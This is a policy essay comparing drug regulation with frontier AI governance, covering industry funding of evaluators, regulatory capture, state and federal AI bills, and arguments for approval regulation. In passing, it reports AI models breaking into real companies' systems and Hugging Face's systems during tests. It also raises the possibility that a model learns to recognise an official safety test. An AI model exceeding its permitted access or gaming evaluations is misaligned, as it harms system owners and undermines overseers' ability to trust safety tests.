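Developers can also influence the results of tests by paying for them. In 2024 OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December, when OpenAI announced a high score on the test. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and no evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement. But outsiders could not consider the arrangement when judging the score until it was disclosed, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

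METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations but has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Access gives a developer influence even without payment. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its August 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR. Readers cannot check whether OpenAI changed the findings, though the approval requirement alone does not show that it did.

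Public funding only partly limits industry influence. Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI, but both depend on voluntary agreements to test closed models before release. Their staff may worry that a harsh report will jeopardize early access to the next model. Carpenter and Moss describe a similar situation, in which a regulator wants to serve the public but holds back for fear of industry retaliation. The EU's AI Office is better protected because it can demand access.

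The FDA gets about two thirds of its budget for human drugs from company fees. Lexchin argues that such fees make the industry a second client of the regulator, alongside the public, and notes that European agencies compete for drug reviews to earn the fees. But a company that dislikes a review must still submit its data if it wants to sell the drug.

### Staff who change sides

The author notes to the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, which Ziosi co-wrote, show how small this field is. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author, now works at Anthropic. He was one of three leaders of the 2025 California report that first proposed the "trust but verify" approach behind the law, and he wrote a chapter on public health law in Carpenter and Moss's book. Dean Ball, who helped draft the White House's AI Action Plan in 2025 and later advised on the Carnegie report, now works at OpenAI. Michael Chen,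 another co-author, moved to the California office that receives companies' incident reports.

Staff also move from companies to government. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously worked at OpenAI. Governments could hardly build such institutes without people who have worked on frontier models.

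Someone's move to a company is not by itself evidence of capture, because they may have held the same views all along. A subtler risk is what James Kwak, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, calls cultural capture, in which regulators come to share the industry's assumptions and can't easily imagine another approach. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices because they hold much of the expertise. People who expect to work with or for those companies may find this more natural than a consumer advocate would. That is a reason to have outside critics review such proposals, but not a reason to dismiss them.

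### Lobbying against state laws

Industry has acted most visibly in the campaign against state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of these laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Congress then considered a long moratorium on them, with support from large technology companies, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Carpenter and Moss count this kind of federal override as a method of corrosive capture, and give the example of American bank regulators who blocked states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks.

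New York's RAISE Act passed despite industry opposition but was weakened before it became law. The legislature approved it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and moved the text closer to California's law. Meanwhile, the political fund Leading the Future had chosen its first target, the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. The fund began with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others.

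New York's tenfold cut to the fines in its AI law, made after a lobbying campaign, is the best candidate so far for corrosive capture in AI. Governor Hochul had another reason for the cut, since matching California made the rules simpler to follow. Even if lobbying caused the cut, the capture was weak, because New York still has a law that companies had tried to stop.

### Companies that ask for binding rules

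AI companies disagree about regulation, so it is misleading to speak of a single industry interest. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, opposed the proposed moratorium on state laws, and in February 2026 gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI safeguards.

Microsoft goes further. It wants compulsory government testing and legal limits on AI systems that improve themselves without meaningful human oversight. It also suggests that governments build on practices emerging in industry while keeping authority over requirements and important decisions, which is similar to how ICH has worked since 2015.

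Some of these proposals would benefit Microsoft's business. It proposes that every AI agent should have a distinct identity, and it sells tools for managing those identities. It also sells cloud computing, and many of the strongest models on its cloud come from other companies, which would pay much of the cost of testing. But Carpenter and Moss's warning applies here too, and Microsoft may still be right about rules that benefit it.

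A company's commitment to safety is harder to dismiss as a pose when the company spends money on it. No American law required the stricter filters that Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that such filters account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. This is the company's own figure, and a reputation for safety probably helps it win customers. The filters still show that a company can hold itself to a stricter standard than the law for a time, but it can withdraw voluntary protections when competition gets tougher.

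### Do the rules favour large firms?

The fixed costs of testing take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a full set of evaluations cost $20 million a year, an invented figure, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. A large company might welcome the cost if it kept rivals away.

Carpenter and Moss discuss a similar argument about American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. The economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had paid to comply, presumably because the cost now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that rules also stay in place through inertia or public support, so the firms' silence is weak evidence that the limits protected them from competition.

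The AI laws so far mostly avoid this problem. SB 53's main duties apply only to large developers, and for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the hypothetical $20 million would be 4 per cent of revenue. Large firms have therefore accepted rules that burden them and exempt most of their rivals, the opposite of an entry barrier. The risk would grow if established companies asked lawmakers to lower the thresholds or to restrict models that anyone can download, which many smaller developers rely on. Such a request could also have a sound safety reason, because a cheap model may be as dangerous as an expensive one. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict between safety and competition by publicly funding tests of small developers' models.

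### Safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding of testers | Companies pay for tests. Regulators check them, partly with money from company fees | Developers run or fund many of the tests. Taxpayers fund AISI, CAISI and the AI Office |
| Disclosure of interests | The EU restricts its regulators' experts. Dagron found no such rule for industry's experts at ICH | California requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
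| Seats for patients or the public | None with a vote at ICH. Anyone may comment on drafts | Civil society groups commented on the EU Code. The Accord includes only companies and the president |
| A regulator with the last word | Yes, on guidelines and on each drug | In the EU, yes. In the United States, no regulator decides whether a model is safe enough for release |

The regulator's final say is the most valuable of these safeguards, but it has limits. In the case of the mouse tests, the FDA could have rejected the industry's validation programme but instead accepted its choice of compounds. A regulator needs its own evidence to use its power well. In AI, that means publicly funded testers with enough computing power and a legal right to examine closed models. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to bring in as assessors would have independent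 funding, but they would still need access to those models.

Open consultation is not enough either, as the absence of comments on S4 shows. Companies can pay people to follow each draft, whereas patients and voters rarely know that one exists. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter want research to concentrate on preventing capture, and their book includes consumer advocates and courts among the possible checks. Governments could fund an advocate to read drafts of AI testing standards and object on the public's behalf, starting with any that the Accord's signatories produce.

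## Whether AI meets the conditions that made the drug path possible

Voluntary drug guidelines became binding under six conditions. One was the regulator's power to refuse a product, which also limits industry's influence on the rules. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions in part, but none fully.

### Six conditions

1. *A public body can refuse market entry.* American law has required approval of new drugs since 1962 and European law since 1965, a generation before ICH. For AI the verdict is no, at least in the West. Nobody has to approve a frontier model before its release in the United States or the EU, and the American review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. The EU's AI Office can order a model off the market afterwards. China has a gate, but it mainly checks whether answers are politically and socially acceptable.
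2. *The test has an agreed meaning.* A heart-rhythm study with an upper limit below 10 milliseconds is negative in Washington, Brussels and Tokyo alike. For AI the verdict is no, because each developer sets its own thresholds and the same score can count as safe at one company and dangerous at another. A policy plan from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies publish a common scale of hazard levels within six months. Its models are the categories for American nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories.
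3. *The method outlasts its drafting.* If a test stays informative for L months after somebody designs it, and agreement on it takes D months, the agreed test is useful for L − D months. For fixed sets of AI tasks the verdict is no. Agents went from half-hour programming tasks to day-long ones within 2026, so even twelve months is a generous guess for L. ICH took nineteen months to turn its draft stability guideline into a final text. Advice on how to build and run tests ages more slowly, and the International Network produced its guidance five months after its list of agreed points.
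4. *One set of tests saves companies money.* The verdict is "only a little so far", because no Western government prescribes a particular test for dangerous abilities that a developer would have to repeat elsewhere. Lawmakers already expect duplication, though. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
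5. *Regulators can check the work.* Drug inspectors can open a laboratory's archive. For AI the verdict is "partly, and only in the EU". American testers see closed models at each company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The EU's AI Office can demand access, but its enforcement team is small.
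6. *A disaster or scandal makes legislators act.* The American drug law of 1938 followed the deaths of about a hundred people from a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and the law of 1962 followed thalidomide. AI has had the scandal but not yet the federal law. After a summer in which models broke into real companies' systems, 11 AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September 2026 and none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports.

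The delay in Congress is weak evidence that AI will take a different course from drugs. Senator Kefauver had held hearings for more than two years before the thalidomide disaster led Congress to pass his bill. Representative Don Beyer and colleagues from both parties are trying to pass AI legislation before a disaster, and Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026) takes its title from their campaign.

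The six conditions also depend on one another. Companies could save money by avoiding duplicate drug trials only because several governments had approval gates with different requirements. Companies open their archives to inspectors because a regulator can reject a study it cannot check. The approval gate produced at least two of the other conditions. It could not by itself produce an agreed or durable test, but it gave companies a reason to pay for one. They would probably not have paid for hundreds of heart-rhythm studies if the FDA had only recommended them and had no power to approve drugs.

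### The debate on approval regulation

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product until a regulator has approved it on the evidence of experiments. Daniel Carpenter, who co-edited the book on regulatory capture, examined this model with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They found that it fits frontier AI badly in four ways:

- The product is hard to define. A regulator could approve the basic model, a version that another company has adapted, or an agent that uses it.
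- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms, so a regulator can't work out how large an experiment has to be.
- The harm can spread. A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, while a model can hurt people who have never used it.
- Many companies share the work of building, adapting and distributing a model, and it is unclear which of them should apply.

Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility that approval would someday work. They expected governments to learn from lighter forms of regulation and from better tests.

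*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out the most detailed plan in response. It covers only the largest AI projects and has two approval gates, one before a large training run and one before deployment. The first gate partly addresses the problem of spreading harm, because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. In 2026, for example, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Medicine has a similar early gate, the FDA's thirty-day review before a drug's first trial in people. Even under this plan, governments would first have to take a series of preparatory measures, some of them urgently, before introducing approval regulation.

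By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use machine learning, about three quarters of them in radiology, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026). Manufacturers can submit a plan for later changes with the device and then update it within that plan, which partly answers the objection that AI products keep changing. But these are mostly narrow systems whose performance reviewers can still assess, and none of them used generative AI. Rost rates the FDA's device rules as strong on accountability and the voluntary commitments of frontier developers as the weakest design among six arrangements for governing AI. One person made all the ratings, and Rost concedes that six cases cannot show whether voluntary commitments look weak because frontier models are hard to oversee or because their institutions are new.

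*The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, called for FDA-style approval of AI in October 2026. Hinton said that a drug company needs about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA and that AI should face at least that much, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026). The burden of proof matters more than the sum. A drug company must show that its product is safe enough, whereas American officials worried about an AI model must find the danger themselves, with whatever access the developer allows.

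Sceptics doubt that anyone is fit to judge whether an AI model has been proven safe. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough, and prefers to apply existing laws to AI sector by sector. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants independent standard-setting and auditing because the White House would control an AI agency. The FDA is also part of the executive branch, but it decides under a statute, on a company's written evidence, and a company can challenge a refusal in court. Gadinis's suspicion would be justified for an AI agency without those constraints. The present White House rejects the comparison with the FDA. When it issued the June order, its adviser David Sacks denied that the order could grow into an "FDA for AI" (NewsBusters,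 *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026).

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a compromise based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers and is overseen by a government commission. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of selling in the United States once the process had been shown to work. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

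This plan reverses the order of events in medicine, where mandatory approval came first and common tests followed. It could work, but it asks companies to help create an approval requirement that they could still block before it takes effect. Industry funding is another weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares it to the fees that credit-rating agencies collected, before the 2008 financial crisis, from the issuers of the bonds they rated. The article proposes letting companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining what counts as safe.

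Congress now has three bills that would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who tests | Who sets the standard | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A licensing regime | Required |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government | The Commerce Secretary could block a release |
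| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Not required, but the government could block dangerous models |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties, who published its outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). None of the three would override stronger state laws. A Senate draft from September combined such an override with the power to block models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed compulsory outside reviews that month, before the two stricter bills appeared (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Its position on those bills will be better evidence of whether the industry accepts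 a gate.

### How fast norms became binding

AI norms have a reputation for moving into law much faster than drug norms did. The dates support this only in part.

| Norm | Adopted | Binding rule | Interval | What the rule demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E6 in Japan | May 1996 | Ordinance of March 1997 | 10 months | Detailed duties on consent, monitoring and records |
| E6 in the EU, in substance | May 1996 | Directive 2001/20/EC, applied from May 2004 | 8 years | Good clinical practice, without naming ICH |
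| E6 in the EU, by name | May 1996 | Article 47 of Regulation 536/2014, applied from January 2022 | Almost 26 years | Taking appropriate account of it |
| Common Technical Document in the United States | November 2000 | Electronic version compulsory from May 2017 | 16½ years | An exact format for the dossier |
| Seoul commitments in California | May 2024 | SB 53, signed in September 2025 and applied from January 2026 | 19 months | Publishing a safety framework and following it |
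| White House commitments in federal law | July 2023 | None by December 2026 | 41 months so far | Nothing yet |

The Seoul commitments and California's SB 53 contain similar duties, but the law does not cite the commitments. The time between them therefore shows only how soon a similar duty followed, and the commitments may have contributed little to the law.

Japan's ordinance shows that a rule can be adopted quickly and still have a lot of content. But experts, including Japanese regulators and company representatives, had already spent years drafting E6, so by 1996 the ministry had a finished text that its own officials had helped to write. California had no such text on AI testing. SB 53 passed quickly partly because it let each developer choose its own tests, so legislators did not have to settle any scientific question. Its speed mostly reflects how little it requires. One measure of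 a rule's content is how much a conscientious company must change its testing to comply. Japan's ordinance required companies to change a great deal, while a developer that already published a good framework could meet SB 53 with modest additions.

Rules with little technical detail can still be worth having early. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to the state and makes false statements about catastrophic risk punishable, and neither provision depends on an agreed test. The EU went further and made evaluation a binding duty a year before it had a Code of Practice to explain it. Similarly, Congress required good drug trials decades before ICH wrote guidelines for them.

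The White House Accord has also moved quickly without becoming binding. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that officials and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of its goals on 3 December 2026. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The deadlines make these promises easier to check, because anyone can see in January whether the companies have hired auditors. But a company that misses a deadline will not be fined or lose access to the market.

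### Norms that stayed voluntary or weakened

People study ICH because its guidelines succeeded, which makes it hard to tell which of its features caused the success. The conditions above would explain little if similar efforts that met them had failed, or if other guidelines had become binding without them.

Veterinary medicines and cosmetics provide a comparison. In 1996 regulators and companies from the EU, Japan and the United States started VICH, a version of ICH for veterinary medicines, which also need approval before sale. As with ICH's guidelines, regulators expect applicants to follow VICH's. In 2007 regulators from the same three markets and Canada started a similar cooperation on cosmetics, which companies can sell in the United States without approval. It publishes reports and recommendations, which American companies don't have to follow. This fits the view that required approval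 is the deciding factor in whether guidelines become binding. But cosmetics are also less dangerous than medicines, which may explain both why the United States doesn't require approval and why there is little pressure for common rules.

Some norms became binding without a regulator that controlled access to a market. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar to agree on precautions for experiments that combine the DNA of different species. The next year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, turned their advice into guidelines that laboratories had to follow to receive its funding. Congress considered legislation in 1977 but passed none. The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years as experiments suggested that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared. An authority can therefore make a norm binding by controlling something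 else people need, and a norm can be relaxed for a good reason.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no such authority behind it. Companies created it in the 1980s, partly to head off stricter law after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. At first it had neither outside audits nor penalties, so members lost little by ignoring it. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared American members with other chemical companies and found evidence that the members improved their environmental performance more slowly.

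AI norms have weakened in at least three ways.

*A new government withdrew the rule.* President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and the voluntary review followed 17 months later, as PPC Land recounts. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the order as defunct. The order was binding, but a later president could revoke it alone, whereas the drug law of 1962 is a statute that only Congress can repeal.

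*Negotiation weakened the rule before adoption.* Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models, and that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plans. Some industry officials wanted to cut the draft order's 90 days of government access to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the signed order set it at 30.

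Two AI companies have loosened safety rules they wrote for themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could reduce its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's main risks. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its protections fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it stopped promising to do this alone, arguing that if one company paused, less careful ones would take the lead, and undertook to publish regular risk reports instead. SB 53, already in force, allowed the change as long as Anthropic published the new framework and its reasons for the change.

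The companies' argument about competitors is serious, because a developer that delays a model for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the public gains little if the second model is just as dangerous. Drug companies don't face this choice over large clinical trials, because their competitors need to run them too. A single company or president could change each of the weakened AI norms, and whoever kept to them while others did not was at a disadvantage.

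### Whether hardening is desirable

The history of drug regulation offers good evidence against making guidelines binding. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and that the delays harmed patients more than the law helped them. Other researchers replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. But even a good test keeps some useful products off the market, as the heart-rhythm rule may have done, and a bad test keeps more of them off.

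A poor AI test could do more damage than a poor drug test if written into law. Developers would train and tune their models with the official test in mind, and a model might learn to recognise it, so passing would become weaker evidence of safety each year. Companies could still present a pass to customers, insurers and courts as proof of care. Officials with a long list of approved models might stop looking for dangers outside the test. Without an official test, a sensible buyer at least knows that nobody has vouched for the model.

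The rules can also apply to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for hospitals. In a simplified version with invented numbers, each company earns an amount equal to the final level of safety and pays the square of the safety it adds.

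- *No rule.* Each adds 0.5, the point at which a little more safety would cost as much as it earns. Final safety is 1, and each makes 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.
- *The specialist alone must reach 0.9.* The developer, who moves first, now adds nothing, because the specialist has to supply the whole 0.9 and still makes a small profit of 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. The developer makes 0.9 instead of 0.75, and final safety falls from 1 to 0.9.
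- *The developer must also add at least 0.5.* Final safety returns to 1.

In the full model, the two companies also bargain over how to share the revenue, and the backfiring persists across a wide range of settings. If sector rules are weak, this result counts against Lorica's preference for regulating AI only where companies apply it. SB 53 and the AI Act's evaluation duty avoid this problem because they bind the developer. But the model assumes that everyone can measure safety as a single number, which AI testers cannot yet do.

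The best argument for making AI testing guidelines binding is that companies have promised to test and then rewritten those promises when competition made them hard to keep. Waiting for a perfect test means relying on such promises while AI agents break into real systems and criminals use AI for attacks. The heart-rhythm rule also shows how an imperfect requirement can lead to a better one, because the studies that companies had to run gave regulators the data to judge a cheaper method. If the rule had been voluntary, companies would probably have run fewer studies and been less willing to share them.

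This argument is stronger, but it supports making only some parts of a rule binding. Regulators could replace the old heart-rhythm test because it was in a guideline, and Congress had written only the general demand for adequate evidence into law. For AI, a statute could set the duty to test, the testers' right to examine closed models and the power to stop a release, and leave the tests in a guideline with a short expiry date. This would avoid what happened in Britain, where the law went on requiring an outdated version of the Declaration of Helsinki.

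The drawback of such a law is the discretion it gives officials. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that proposals in California and Congress would allow emergency shutdowns of AI systems without defining what evidence triggers them. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, while most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. During that time the Secretary would have to judge models case by case, as the FDA judged drugs in the 1960s. The FDA had its own medical reviewers, but the Commerce Department would need to find people with comparable skill in testing frontier models, most of whom now work for AI companies.
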